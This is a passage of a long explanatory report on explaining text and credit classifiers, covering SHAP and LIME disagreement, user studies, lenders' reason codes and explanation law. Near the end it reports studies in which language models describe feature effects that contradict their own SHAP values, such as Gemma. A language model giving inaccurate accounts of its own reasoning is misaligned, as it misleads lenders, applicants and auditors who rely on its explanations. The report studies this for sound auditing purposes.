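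The logistic regression's weights showed this bias, with names such as "AP", "Natural News" and "Breitbart" among the 50 largest. The researchers then ranked the features by their average absolute SHAP value over all the articles. Nearly all the publishers' names dropped out of the top 50. Common words replaced them, including "the", which ranked 6,557th by weight. The overlap between the two lists never exceeded 59%. Bašić and colleagues concluded that SHAP might not be suitable for text.

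This conclusion goes too far, because the two lists measure different things. A weight states how much a feature counts when it is present, while an average SHAP value also depends on how often the feature varies. In the bank's 10,000 messages, 100 contain "stolen", 2,000 contain "not" and 5,000 contain "card". Rule A then gives these results:

| Word | Size of weight | Average size of SHAP value |
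|---|---|---|
| stolen | 3 | 0.06 |
| not | 1 | 0.32 |
| card | 0.5 | 0.25 |

"Stolen" has the largest weight but the lowest average SHAP value, even though each SHAP value is exact for the model. Publishers' names probably dropped down the list for the same reason, since each appears in relatively few articles.

The researchers also found the same word listed as the top reason for "reliable" in one article and for "unreliable" in another. They call this impossible for a linear model, but a linear model's SHAP value for a word changes sign when the word's feature value goes from above average to below average.

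Their results are still a useful warning to auditors that a chart of average SHAP values could hide a classifier's heavy reliance on a rare word, such as the name of a small town. An auditor with access to the weights should read them directly. With a less readable model, the auditor can look for words with large attributions in the few documents that contain them.

### When methods disagree

When BERT classified a sentence from a film review, one explanation method ranked "eastwood" as the most important word. Two others, including LIME, ranked it as the least important, and integrated gradients ranked it in the middle. As Bastings and colleagues point out, a developer who wanted to know whether the model relied on actors' names would learn little from these rankings.

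In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna and colleagues (2022) interviewed data scientists, 84% of whom said they encountered conflicts between explanation methods in their day-to-day work. Some disagreement is harmless because the methods answer different questions, as LIME and Anchors do, but a data scientist who must give a customer one explanation still has to choose between them.

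The type of model affects how much explanation methods disagree. Soon after BERT appeared, Lai, Cai and Tan's *Many Faces of Feature Importance* compared the top words from LIME, SHAP and each model's built-in scores on restaurant reviews, film review sentences and fake hotel reviews. The built-in scores were weights for a linear support vector machine, gain for XGBoost, and attention for an LSTM and BERT. The methods generally agreed less on the LSTM and BERT than on the other two models, and LIME and SHAP differed especially often on the LSTM. Agreement was usually lower on longer texts.

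Lai and colleagues also compared which words the models ranked as most important. On restaurant reviews, the built-in scores of the support vector machine and XGBoost shared roughly five or six of their top ten words, while those of the support vector machine and BERT shared about three. Some of this gap may arise because BERT's built-in scores come from attention, which is a doubtful measure of importance. LIME made the models look more alike, probably because it uses only their outputs. Models did not reliably share more top words when they gave a review the same label than when they disagreed. A bank that replaces one classifier with another could therefore make the same decision about a customer but give different reasons for it.

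Tests don't always settle which method to trust, because they disagree too. Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *EvalxNLP*, present software that compares eight explanation methods for transformers. They consider removing words completely an inaccurate test, so they use "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency that partly obscure words instead. On film reviews, the plain gradient scored best on both soft measures, although the paper's text names DeepLIFT as the best. But the plain gradient came last on another measure of faithfulness, which tracks the model's performance as the top-ranked words are removed. DeepLIFT came first on that measure, and LIME came first on a fourth. SHAP's highlights were closest to those of human readers, which makes them the most plausible but not the most faithful.

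Developers can also try to prevent disagreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes controlling it during training, so that different methods give more similar explanations of the finished model. This would spare staff some choices between conflicting explanations, but methods can agree and still be wrong, as happened in Xie and Al-Moubayed's experiment.

It is probably better to decide what the explanation is for and test that directly. To check whether one word changed the outcome, a data scientist can delete it and rerun the classifier. To choose a method for finding hidden shortcuts, a developer can plant a shortcut in the bank's own training data and see which methods find it. A model's supplier can manipulate its explanations, so a buyer or regulator has reason to run such tests independently.

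### Are attributions more faithful for feature-based models?

Linear models on readable features are easier to explain than transformers. Their SHAP values in log-odds follow exactly from the weights, and LIME came close to the correct ranking of words in Lopardo and Garreau's tests on logistic regression. Anyone with access to a linear model can check a feature's attribution against its weight, which isn't possible with a transformer.

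The case for tree ensembles is much weaker. TreeSHAP avoids the sampling noise of KernelSHAP, and zeros are ordinary inputs for a forest trained on word counts. Lai and colleagues' finding that methods agree more about XGBoost than about neural networks also supports tree ensembles, but methods can agree without being faithful. SHAP values also don't show how words act together in a forest, just as they don't in a transformer.

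Removal scores depend on how confident a model is and how widely it spreads its evidence, as well as on the explanation, so comparing a forest's score with a transformer's would not show which model is easier to explain. KernelSHAP's comprehensiveness ranged from 0.39 to 0.59 across four of Delaunay's models, even though all four came from the same family of transformers. The linear model with 40 equally important words would score far lower than any of these on its top word, even though its attributions are exact.

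A fairer test would be to plant the same shortcut in the training data of a linear model, a forest and a transformer, confirm that each model had learned it, and count how often SHAP and LIME ranked it first. A single marker might be too easy to find to reveal differences between the models, as it was for every method in Delaunay's test. A shortcut that depends on word order wouldn't work either, because a model that only counts words can't learn it. A rule that accepts any of several words would suit all three models, and such a rule has already exposed differences between LIME and SHAP.

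## Whether explanations help people judge a classifier

Even a faithful explanation doesn't help a bank much if its staff misread it or can't act on it. Researchers test whether explanations help by showing people a classifier's outputs with or without explanations and measuring what they can then do. Someone who understands Rule B, for example, can predict that it won't flag "phone not stolen". They may notice that it misses the fraud report "card stolen, not lost", and make a better decision by calling that customer anyway. Or they may just trust the rule more, which doesn't help if the rule is wrong.

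### Predicting the output

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether explanations help people predict a neural network's outputs. The 32 participants were students who had taken a computer science or statistics course. In one test, the students studied 16 examples with the network's outputs and predicted its outputs for new examples. They then studied the first 16 again, this time with explanations, and repeated their predictions. In another test, they predicted the network's output for an edited version of an example. The network was wrong on half of the test examples, so students couldn't predict its outputs well just by giving the correct answers.

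LIME raised the students' accuracy by 11 percentage points, from about 71%, on a table of personal details used to predict income. On sentences from film reviews, LIME raised accuracy by only 1 point, from about 63%, and Anchors raised it by 2. The margins of error for text were over 9 points, so a useful effect is still possible.

An example from the study suggests why LIME may not help much with text. The network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. LIME gave five of its words tiny weights, which suggested that none of them mattered much. But replacing three of those words, "bittersweet", "rich" and "human", made the rating negative. LIME measures the effect of removing words, while the students had to predict the effect of replacing them.

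The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. LIME got the highest average rating for text, 4.8 out of 7, although it added almost nothing to their accuracy. Across all the methods, Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted text outputs better when they rated an explanation more highly. So a bank that asks staff which explanation tool they like could choose one that doesn't help them.

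### Editing reviews to change the answer

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) compared a readable model, logistic regression on TF-IDF values, with a transformer, BERT, at detecting fakes among the same hotel reviews. Logistic regression was right 87.8% of the time and BERT 89.8%, while people are right only about 60% of the time on this task.

The 173 participants, recruited online, first guessed whether a model would call a review fake. They then had three minutes to edit the review to lower the model's confidence in its answer, and could see how each edit changed that confidence. They had to preserve the experience the review described, but could replace "My husband and I" with "We". Each participant worked on 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews. Some groups saw important words highlighted, but only in the training reviews.

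For logistic regression, the highlights showed the model's own weights. For BERT, they came from LIME, integrated gradients or a linear "student" model trained to imitate BERT. The last group in the table also saw a list of the student's 20 strongest words for each category.

| Model and explanation | Correct guesses of the model's answer | Answers reversed in training | Answers reversed in the test | Average fall in confidence in the test (points) |
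|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, none | 53.1% | 8.2% | 15.0% | 5.9 |
| Logistic regression, own weights | 54.5% | 36.7% | 16.0% | 8.9 |
| BERT, none | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
| BERT, student's weights | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| BERT, student's weights and word lists | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

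No explanation clearly improved people's guesses, which were only slightly better than chance. This was true even for logistic regression, which many people would call interpretable.

The logistic regression's weights helped people a great deal while they were visible, but most of the benefit disappeared when the highlights were removed. In the test, people who had seen the weights reversed about as many of the model's answers as those who had not, though they lowered its confidence by 3 points more. The paper's text reports this difference as statistically significant, but the 95% interval in its table includes zero (−0.2 to 6.0), so the evidence is weak.

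LIME's explanations did not help people edit reviews to lower BERT's confidence, even while people could see them. People did pay attention to the explanations, since 67% of their first word substitutions were on the top fifth of highlighted words. However, editing those words lowered BERT's confidence less than editing words highlighted by integrated gradients or the student model.

The word lists produced the largest gain in the test, raising the share of reversed answers by 19 points (95% interval 11 to 27). A word list is a post-hoc explanation, but it resembles a readable model because each word has the same weight in every review. That probably makes it easier to learn than LIME's attributions, which can change between reviews. No group saw a word list for logistic regression, where the list would be exact, so the study can't show whether people would have learned even more from an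 exact list. People who can push a model towards another answer also can't necessarily tell when its original answer was wrong.

### Catching a readable model's mistakes

Evidence on whether readable models help people spot errors comes from a study of apartment prices, not text classification. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people across four experiments to estimate New York apartment prices with help from a linear model. The model used either two features (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions. Both models predicted the same price for nearly every apartment, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

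In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. Those who saw all eight weights were worst, and did less well than people who saw no weights. The two-feature group reported slightly more confidence in the model than people who had eight features and no weights, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but did not follow its predictions more closely.

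The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not, although the weights showed exactly where it came from. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices had the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the apartment itself. When the researchers added a note pointing out unusual apartments, the difference almost disappeared. People who saw the weights also corrected mistakes better in an experiment where they gave their own estimate before seeing the model. A bank could likewise have staff read a complaint and form a view before they see the classifier's score.

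Direct interpretability therefore helped people predict the output of a two-feature model and edit reviews while the weights were visible. It did not help them catch mistakes. An eight-feature model already confused people, and a text classifier can have thousands of word weights. Direct interpretability still lets an auditor check the model exactly, but these studies give no good reason to think that it generally helps people more than post-hoc explanation does. Neither study compared a model's own weights with SHAP or LIME explanations of the same model.

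### Better decisions or more confidence

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested SHAP on the kind of work that banks do. They collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five datasets, including credit applications and real financial transactions, and the models were logistic regression and LightGBM. Participants decided whether each case was risky, either with no explanation or with a bar chart of SHAP values and short written reasons. The researchers compared eight versions of SHAP, which differed in how they filled in absent features.

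None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy. Compared with no explanation, the odds of a correct decision were between 24% lower and 19% higher, and all of these differences could be due to chance. But with three of the versions, including conditional SHAP, the odds of reporting a higher level of confidence rose by 49% to 58%. Analysts who are more confident but no more accurate may be less willing to reconsider a wrong decision.

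The study also gives a reason not to choose explanations by removal tests alone. SHAP with a baseline of zero did best on a deletion test, but participants rated it the most confusing of the eight. This result may not apply to word counts, for which zero is a more natural baseline than for income or age. All five datasets were tables, and Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that results may differ for language.

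Counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have reversed the model's answer, may help more than explanations based on the importance of each feature. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan requests. Feature-importance explanations did not improve their accuracy. Counterfactual explanations did, even though people found them harder to understand, and people who saw them relied more on the model when it was right.

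Cesarini and colleagues asked 42 people to classify film reviews with and without hints. The hints explained a linear support vector machine and came from LIME, Anchors, or a decision tree or logistic regression trained to imitate it. Anchors sped up people's answers the most, which the researchers treated as a sign of usefulness, although a faster answer isn't necessarily a better one. But when 39 people chose the explanation they trusted most, 27 chose logistic regression, nine chose the decision tree, two chose LIME and one chose Anchors.

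Participants explained their choices by saying, for example, that the words were related to films. They were judging whether the explanation was plausible, not whether it was faithful. The logistic regression agreed with the support vector machine on 99% of reviews, but participants could not have known that from the words alone.

Information that doesn't explain a decision may also increase trust. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) describes an experiment with a biased model that made decisions about bar exam candidates. Some participants saw a candidate's profile, the decision and basic facts about where the model came from, while others also saw statistics about its accuracy. As the title indicates, the researchers concluded that such information can lead people to support a model that doesn't deserve it.

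### Misreading the display

Explanations of text often highlight each word, using a stronger colour for a higher attribution. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether people read these colours correctly. They showed 50 people 150 sentences each and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to the model. The colours were random, so people's answers should have depended only on the colour.

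Colour had the largest effect on people's ratings, but word length also mattered. Ratings rose with length up to about eight letters, perhaps because a longer word has a larger coloured area, and then fell. People also gave higher ratings to words with strong positive or negative meanings, which suggests they confused what influenced the model with what would have influenced them. For "card not stolen", SHAP gives "not" and "stolen" attributions of equal size under Rule B, but a reader might still think "stolen" had more influence because it is longer and more striking.

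Word length also affected ratings in a German study with 25 people and in another English study with 60 people, which used integrated gradients instead of random colours. A word's position in the sentence affected ratings only in the German study. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) found the word-length effect again with SHAP values on sentences from Wikipedia. Replacing colours with bar charts removed the effect in Schuff and colleagues' last study, so this problem may be easy to fix.

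SHAP plots can confuse people too. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts considered what explanations should offer under the EU's data protection law. Several found the plots unclear or of limited use, including one who called them "too difficult for me". Two thought they might mislead people.

In some languages, people may not be able to read the labels on SHAP and LIME charts. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* examines standard charts for Arabic, Persian, Hebrew and Urdu, which are written from right to left. The charts often put letters in the wrong order or separated letters that should join, although the attributions were unaffected. The classifiers used logistic regression on TF-IDF values, so even a simple model's explanation could be unreadable.

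To measure the problem, the researchers drew 200 words per language as chart labels and had text-recognition software read them. The error rate, roughly the share of characters the software got wrong, was 82% for Arabic, 84% for Persian and Hebrew, and 98% for Urdu. The study didn't test human readers, who might work out some of the words.

The fault is in Matplotlib, the program that draws the charts. Version 3.11.0, released in June 2026, cut the error rate to about 1% for Arabic and Persian, 15% for Hebrew and 34% for Urdu. Most of the remaining errors probably come from the recognition software, which made similar mistakes on correctly drawn Hebrew and Urdu. But the new version also reverses the text, without any warning, in charts that use a common workaround for the old fault. With the workaround, the error rate was about 1% for Arabic and Persian and 13% for Hebrew under the old version,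 but between 82% and 84% for all three under the new one. For Urdu, the workaround failed under both versions. An institution that explains decisions in these languages should therefore have a fluent reader check its charts after every software update.

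## How lenders turn attributions into reasons

When a US lender refuses credit, it has to tell the applicant the main reasons, usually no more than four. Many lenders choose these from a list of reason codes, which are short standard grounds such as insufficient income. A model may have several hundred features, each with its own attribution, and the way the lender reduces them to a few reasons can change which reasons the applicant sees, even when the model and the applicant stay the same.

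### Where text enters

Most credit models rely on tables of income, debts and past payments, but lenders also hold a lot of text. Borrowers on peer-to-peer platforms describe why they want a loan, loan officers write assessments, and customers send complaints. *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk* (2025), a review of research on language models in lending, also lists work on news headlines, money laundering and suspicious activity.

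A model that uses text is easiest to explain if the developer turns the text into readable measures and adds them to the tabular data, as Wang and colleagues did with complaints. Each measure then has its own attribution, which could support a reason code. Kriebel and Stitz (2022), in *Credit Default Prediction from User-Generated Text in Peer-to-Peer Lending Using Deep Learning*, found that word frequencies and topics captured a substantial amount about credit risk, though neural networks outperformed them in almost all cases. Simple networks that average the embeddings of a text's words did about as well as BERT and RoBERTa, but they don't help with reason codes, because an averaged embedding is no more readable than one from BERT.

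Lenders can find it hard to turn even a readable word into a reason. *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction* (2024) added loan assessments written by people and by ChatGPT to conventional credit data. The text improved default predictions, but the effect of an important word depended heavily on its context. A lender therefore couldn't safely assign one fixed reason to each word.

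Other systems give financial records to a language model as text. *LendNova* (2026) describes one that reads raw credit bureau records without hand-built features. In *JevRisk* (2026), ordinary code first checks for warning signs, such as a single cash deposit of $10,000 or more. The code lists each sign with its definition, whether it is present and the figure behind it. A language model then judges the case. An investigator can check every warning sign against the records, but can't check how the language model weighed them.

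### One score for a loan description

Sanz-Guerrero and Arroyo gave XGBoost eight ordinary features and a risk score from 0 to 1 that BERT assigned to each loan description. Adding the score raised AUC, a measure of how well the model ranks loans by risk, from 0.658 to 0.664. The gain is small, perhaps partly because the data contain only loans that the platform had already approved.

The BERT score became the third most important feature in XGBoost, and income and the debt-to-income ratio became less important. The score correlates weakly with both, so it may contain some of the same information. If so, a lender may now report as a risky description part of what it would once have reported as low income.

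SHAP shows how much the BERT score mattered for individual loans. For a borrower who wanted to build a swimming pool, a score of 0.37 lowered the log-odds of default by 0.47, the largest contribution for that loan, and XGBoost correctly predicted repayment. For another borrower, who wanted to consolidate debts, a score of 0.686 moved XGBoost towards a correct prediction of default. This borrower was three months behind on a loan, had just paid for a parent's funeral and the transport of the body to Nicaragua, and wrote in imperfect English.

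The SHAP value for the second loan doesn't show which of these details raised the BERT score, because the chart would look the same whichever one did. A lender could defend missed payments as a reason for refusal, but not spelling mistakes or a link to Nicaragua, which may reveal national origin. Several of the five descriptions with the highest risk scores contain spelling or grammar errors, and four of the five borrowers repaid, which suggests that the concern is realistic.

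Sanz-Guerrero and Arroyo acknowledge that this opacity makes the method hard to use in practice, and suggest applying LIME or Anchors to BERT. That would explain the BERT score but not the final prediction, because XGBoost's output doesn't change evenly with the score. Scores below 0.4 lower the log-odds by 0.4 to 0.6, while only scores above 0.7 raise them by as much. A better approach would be to delete a phrase, such as the one about missed payments, and run both models again. A lender might also decide that a gain of less than 0.01 in AUC isn't worth a feature it can't explain.

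### From a boosted-tree score to a reason code

Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, worked with the research organisation FinRegLab to study how lenders explain refusals. With a boosted-tree model, the process has roughly five steps:

1. Choose a baseline, such as the average applicant or a group of approved applicants.
2. Compute attributions. TreeSHAP divides the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's score among the features.
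3. Group related features and add up their attributions.
4. Rank the groups by how much they counted against the applicant.
5. Translate the top groups into reason codes, usually with a table that staff have drawn up in advance.

The lender must also include any reason from outside the model. For example, if the lender automatically refuses everyone with a bankruptcy, no SHAP value will show this.

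Grouping related features can change which reason comes first. Suppose a model has separate features for payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late, and each lowers an applicant's score by 0.6 points. High use of available credit lowers it by 1.5 points, so it comes first when the features are ranked separately. But the three late-payment features together lower the score by 1.8 points, which puts them first if they are grouped. Grouping seems sensible here, since an applicant would probably regard all three as the same problem.

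The ranking also has to account for each attribution's sign. If the lender ranks attributions by absolute size, a long employment history that helped the applicant could be listed as a reason for refusal.

### One applicant, two baselines

Suppose a lender approves applicants who score at least 7.5 on this formula:

score = 2(income in tens of thousands) − 0.05(utilisation %) − 1(enquiries)

Utilisation is the share of available credit in use, and enquiries are recent applications for credit. An applicant who earns $40,000, uses 60% of their credit and has three enquiries scores 8 − 3 − 3 = 2. The table compares this applicant with an average applicant and with one who was barely approved.

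| | Applicant | Average applicant | Points lost against average | Barely approved applicant | Points lost against barely approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $40,000 | $60,000 | 4 | $45,000 | 1 |
| Utilisation | 60% | 30% | 1.5 | 10% | 2.5 |
| Enquiries | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Score | 2 | 8.5 | 6.5 in total | 7.5 | 5.5 in total |

The main reason is low income if the applicant is compared with the average applicant, but high utilisation if the comparison is with a barely approved one, in which case income comes last. Both sets of attributions are exact because the formula is additive. Blattner and Spiess note that US guidance lets lenders compare a refused applicant with the average applicant or with people at or just above the passing score. It also allows other methods that give substantially similar results, although the two comparisons it names give different main reasons in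 this example.

The reasons also depend on which barely approved applicant the lender uses for comparison. Someone with an income of $55,000, 30% utilisation and two enquiries also scores 7.5, and compared with that person, income is again the main reason. Averaging over many people near the threshold makes the result less arbitrary. The lender should also choose a baseline before looking at any refusals, so that it can't pick the one that gives the most convenient reasons.

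None of these lists shows the applicant how to get approved. Raising income to the average of $60,000 would bring the score only to 6. But an applicant who paid off their cards and had no recent enquiries would score 8 and be approved on the same income.

A real boosted-tree model also includes interactions between features. Suppose the trees subtract two points only if an applicant has utilisation above 50% and more than two enquiries. For an applicant who meets both conditions, SHAP attributes one lost point to each feature if the baseline is the average applicant, but both points to enquiries if the baseline is an applicant with 60% utilisation and one enquiry. Whatever the baseline, the applicant would recover both points by fixing either problem.

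### Tests on 3,000 refused applicants

Blattner and Spiess tested explanation tools on credit bureau data from across the United States. Their models included a logistic regression with a few dozen features, as well as an XGBoost model and a neural network with hundreds. They selected 3,000 people whose chance of default was above 10% according to the XGBoost model, and treated them as if they had been refused credit. Five companies and four open-source tools were then used to identify the four features that counted most against each person.

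Nobody knew the true reasons for the refusals, so the researchers used two indirect tests. In the first, they looked for another applicant with similar values for the four features. If the model would approve that applicant, something else probably caused the refusal. In the second, they changed the refused applicant's four features, mostly for the better, and checked whether the model would then approve the application. The table shows average results for tools that ranked features by signed SHAP values, for LIME, and for four features chosen at random.

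| Method | Logistic regression: similar applicants accepted | Logistic regression: approved after changes | Complex models: similar applicants accepted | Complex models: approved after changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, signed | 9% | 9% | 4% | 13% |
| LIME | 18% | 16% | 28% | 3% |
| Random features | 27% | 2% | 33% | 2% |

A low figure is better for similar applicants and a high one for changes. SHAP did well on the complex models, where LIME was little better than random. On logistic regression, LIME did better than SHAP on the test of changes, which makes sense because LIME fits a linear model.

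LIME's poor result on the complex models may come partly from how the tools ranked features. Two of the three LIME tools ranked them by absolute size, as did two SHAP tools that the table leaves out. With those SHAP tools, the complex models accepted about 19% of similar applicants, compared with 4% for signed SHAP. Ignoring the sign can therefore make results much worse, even when the attributions come from the same method.

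In the test of similar applicants, a feature could do well because it is correlated with the real cause, since people with the same late payments probably resemble each other in other ways. The test of changes partly guards against this. With the complex models, changing the features selected by signed SHAP always lowered the predicted risk more than changing the features most closely correlated with them.

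Even among the four signed SHAP tools, the share of similar applicants accepted ranged from 3% to 17% on logistic regression. One company considered only certain kinds of feature, and the tools may also have used different baselines. So a lender's poor choices can lead to bad reason codes even when the model is readable.

Two signed SHAP tools agreed on an average of 2.4 of the four features for logistic regression and 1.8 for the complex models. For LIME, the figures were 1.1 and 0.3. Sorting features into 14 broad types, such as loan balance or severe delinquency, raised SHAP's agreement on the complex models to about 2.3. Two lenders with the same model and applicant could still give largely different reasons. The researchers could not check how well the features translate into words, because the credit bureau required them to hide many feature names.

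The simpler models had a clearer advantage when the researchers looked for a realistic route to approval within a year. For logistic regression, the tools suggested an average of eight changes per person, which led to approval in 80% of cases. For XGBoost, they suggested 62 changes and succeeded in 36% of cases. For the large neural network, they suggested 137 changes and succeeded in 27% of cases. One tool found changes that led XGBoost to approve 98% of applicants, but it needed an average of 235 changes per person. For about a third of applicants, the route to approval shared no features with the stated reasons.

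This is some of the best evidence for simpler models in lending, though their advantage seems to come largely from having fewer features. When hundreds of features each have a small effect, changing four of them rarely reverses a refusal. A linear text classifier with 10,000 word weights could have the same problem.

### Credit data with a known answer

Alonso and Carbó (2022), in *Accuracy of Explanations of Machine Learning Models for Credit Decisions*, tested explanations directly by generating artificial credit data in which they set how important each feature was for default. They trained XGBoost and a neural network on the data, then compared the true importance ranking with the rankings from SHAP and permutation importance. SHAP was generally more accurate, particularly for XGBoost, but the accuracy of both methods varied a great deal with the data and the model.

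The artificial features were only weakly correlated, which probably made the task easier than it would be on real credit records, where debts, late payments and credit ratings tend to be correlated. The study also ranks features across all applicants, so it can't show whether SHAP identifies the right reasons for a single refusal. Finally, the true ranking describes the data rather than the trained model, so if a model learned to rely on the wrong features, a faithful explanation of it would score badly. Alonso and Carbó partly address this by checking how a model's accuracy affects the accuracy of its explanations.

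### When a language model assesses the borrower

A lender could also describe an applicant to a large language model and ask for a probability of repayment and the reasons for it. AlMarri and colleagues compared this approach with LightGBM on Lending Club loans, using 21 features. LightGBM, trained on about 317,000 loans, had an AUC of 0.73. Three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, given no training examples, scored between 0.61 and 0.67. Larger language models may do better.

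The researchers computed SHAP values for 250 loans. LightGBM relied most on sub-grade, a detailed version of Lending Club's risk grade, while all three language models relied most on the grade itself. Sub-grade already includes the grade, so this difference matters less than it appears to. Added together, the two rank first for all four models, though the sum is only a rough guide because their effects on a loan could cancel. Either grade would still make a poor reason code, because an applicant who learns that the lender's own risk grade was too low doesn't know what lowered it.

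Another difference was that a higher interest rate raised the predicted chance of repayment in LightGBM but lowered it in the language models. LightGBM's pattern may arise because the sub-grade already accounts for most of the risk that a high rate reflects. But a lender that used this pattern as a reason code would be telling a refused applicant that their interest rate was too low.

Lenders can prevent such results by constraining a model so that, for example, a higher income never counts against an applicant. Such constraints may reduce accuracy only slightly. In IE University's *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making*, a constrained credit model was easier to explain than the unconstrained one, and their accuracy differed only in the second decimal place. The features with the largest SHAP values overall stayed mostly the same. However, even a small loss of accuracy can be costly in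 lending, according to the article.

AlMarri and colleagues also asked the language models how certain features affect repayment. All three answered that a higher debt-to-income ratio makes repayment less likely. But the SHAP values for one of them, Gemma, showed that high ratios raised its predicted chance of repayment. A lender that used Gemma's answer as a reason code would have given a plausible but incorrect reason for the model's prediction.

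In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) repeated this check on a larger scale, with four language models and three tables covering bankruptcies of Polish companies, loan repayments, and licences of finance workers in Hong Kong. They asked each model whether each of 47 features had a positive, negative or neutral effect, then compared its answers with the SHAP values. Guessing would match the SHAP values about a third of the time.

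| Language model | Agreement with SHAP | Agreement when also asked for a short explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.0% | 29.4% |

Only Gemma's answers matched SHAP more than half the time, and two models did about as well as guessing. Asking for an explanation helped a little. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the answers came from the feature names, since words such as "profit" imply a direction however the model uses the numbers. They suggest replacing the names with neutral labels in the prompt as a possible remedy.

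The study may understate how well the models can describe themselves. The models had to say what effect a feature would have on the task, not on their own predictions, so a model could give a sensible answer about bankruptcy that didn't match its own behaviour. Some models also predicted poorly, and two did worse than chance on the licence data. The SHAP values are estimates too, based on only four random orders of the features per case. Even so, each case took roughly 440 runs of the language model, which would be expensive for a lender that had to explain every refusal.

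## What the law asks of an explanation

Legislators mostly regulate the explanation an institution gives, not the kind of model it uses. None of the laws in this section requires a linear model, bans a transformer or names SHAP or LIME. The laws differ in who receives the explanation and what it must contain.

| Rule | Who must explain what | To whom | Would SHAP or LIME be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
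| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The lender: its specific main reasons | Refused applicant | SHAP can help select the reasons, but the lender must put them into words |
| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | Whoever used a credit score: the factors that lowered it most | Person affected | SHAP can help rank the factors |
| US guidance on bank models | The bank: why its model is sound | Its own reviewers and supervisors | Either can be part of the evidence |
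| Colorado's law on automated decisions | The company: the decision and the system's role in it | Person affected | No |
| EU data protection law | The organisation: the logic behind an automated decision | Person affected | Not on its own |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive | The lender: its credit assessment | Loan applicant | Not on its own |
| EU AI Act | The organisation using the system: its role and the main elements of the decision | Person affected | Not on its own |

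### Reasons for refusing credit

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as published by govinfo, a US lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. A refused applicant is entitled to a statement of the specific reasons. The lender can send this statement automatically or tell the applicant how to ask for it. In the second case, the applicant has 60 days to ask and the lender has 30 days to reply, according to the text on OpenJurist.

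Regulation B, which puts the Act into practice, requires the lender to give its principal reasons. It isn't enough to tell applicants that they fell short of internal standards or didn't reach the required score. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of this part of the regulation, adds several details:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
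- The lender can't leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant would find it puzzling. The example is the age of a car.
- The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is acceptable, without adding that it was too short.
- There is no required number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help.

These rules are strict about accuracy but don't require the lender to tell the applicant very much. If a word-count model marks down loan descriptions that contain "urgent", the lender could apparently give "use of the word 'urgent' in your loan description" as a reason. The applicant might find this baffling, but it would accurately name the factor.

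A lender would find it harder to write a lawful reason based on the BERT risk score in Sanz-Guerrero and Arroyo's model. Telling borrowers that their descriptions received a high risk score seems little better than telling them they failed to reach the required score. The lender would probably have to find out what in the description produced the score. Readable inputs may therefore matter more for this duty than a simple final model.

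Many lenders combine a scoring model with human judgment. If an applicant passes the scoring stage but a loan officer refuses the loan, the reasons given for the refusal must come from the officer's review, even if the model used the same factors. If the score falls in a grey area and the officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both stages. A SHAP chart of the model would be irrelevant in the first case and incomplete in the second.

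The Fair Credit Reporting Act imposes a separate duty when someone makes an unfavourable decision using a credit score based on a credit report. It also applies to employers, landlords and insurers who rely on credit reports. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) quotes the Act's definition of the key factors, which must be listed in order of their effect on the score, normally with no more than four. This wording nearly describes an attribution, but "effect" could mean a factor's share of the score or how much the score would change if the factor were altered. These can differ a lot when features interact, as "stolen" in Rule B showed. Listing the key factors behind a credit score doesn't satisfy the duty to give reasons for refusing the loan.

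### How SHAP fits Regulation B

The official interpretation is the source of both comparisons in the previous section, with the average applicant and with applicants at or slightly above the passing score. Under either method, the reasons are the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the group's average. For an additive model, interventional SHAP reproduces either method exactly when the lender uses that method's group as the baseline.

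This match doesn't hold for boosted trees and transformers because they don't give each factor a separate number of points. The interpretation also allows any method whose results are substantially similar to those of the two examples, but it doesn't explain how to judge similarity when a lender can't apply either example directly. SHAP seems a natural extension, and the tests by Blattner and Spiess give some support for using it with complex credit models. But a lender with an additive model has a stronger legal position. This favors linear models and explainable boosting machines without interactions, but not random forests.

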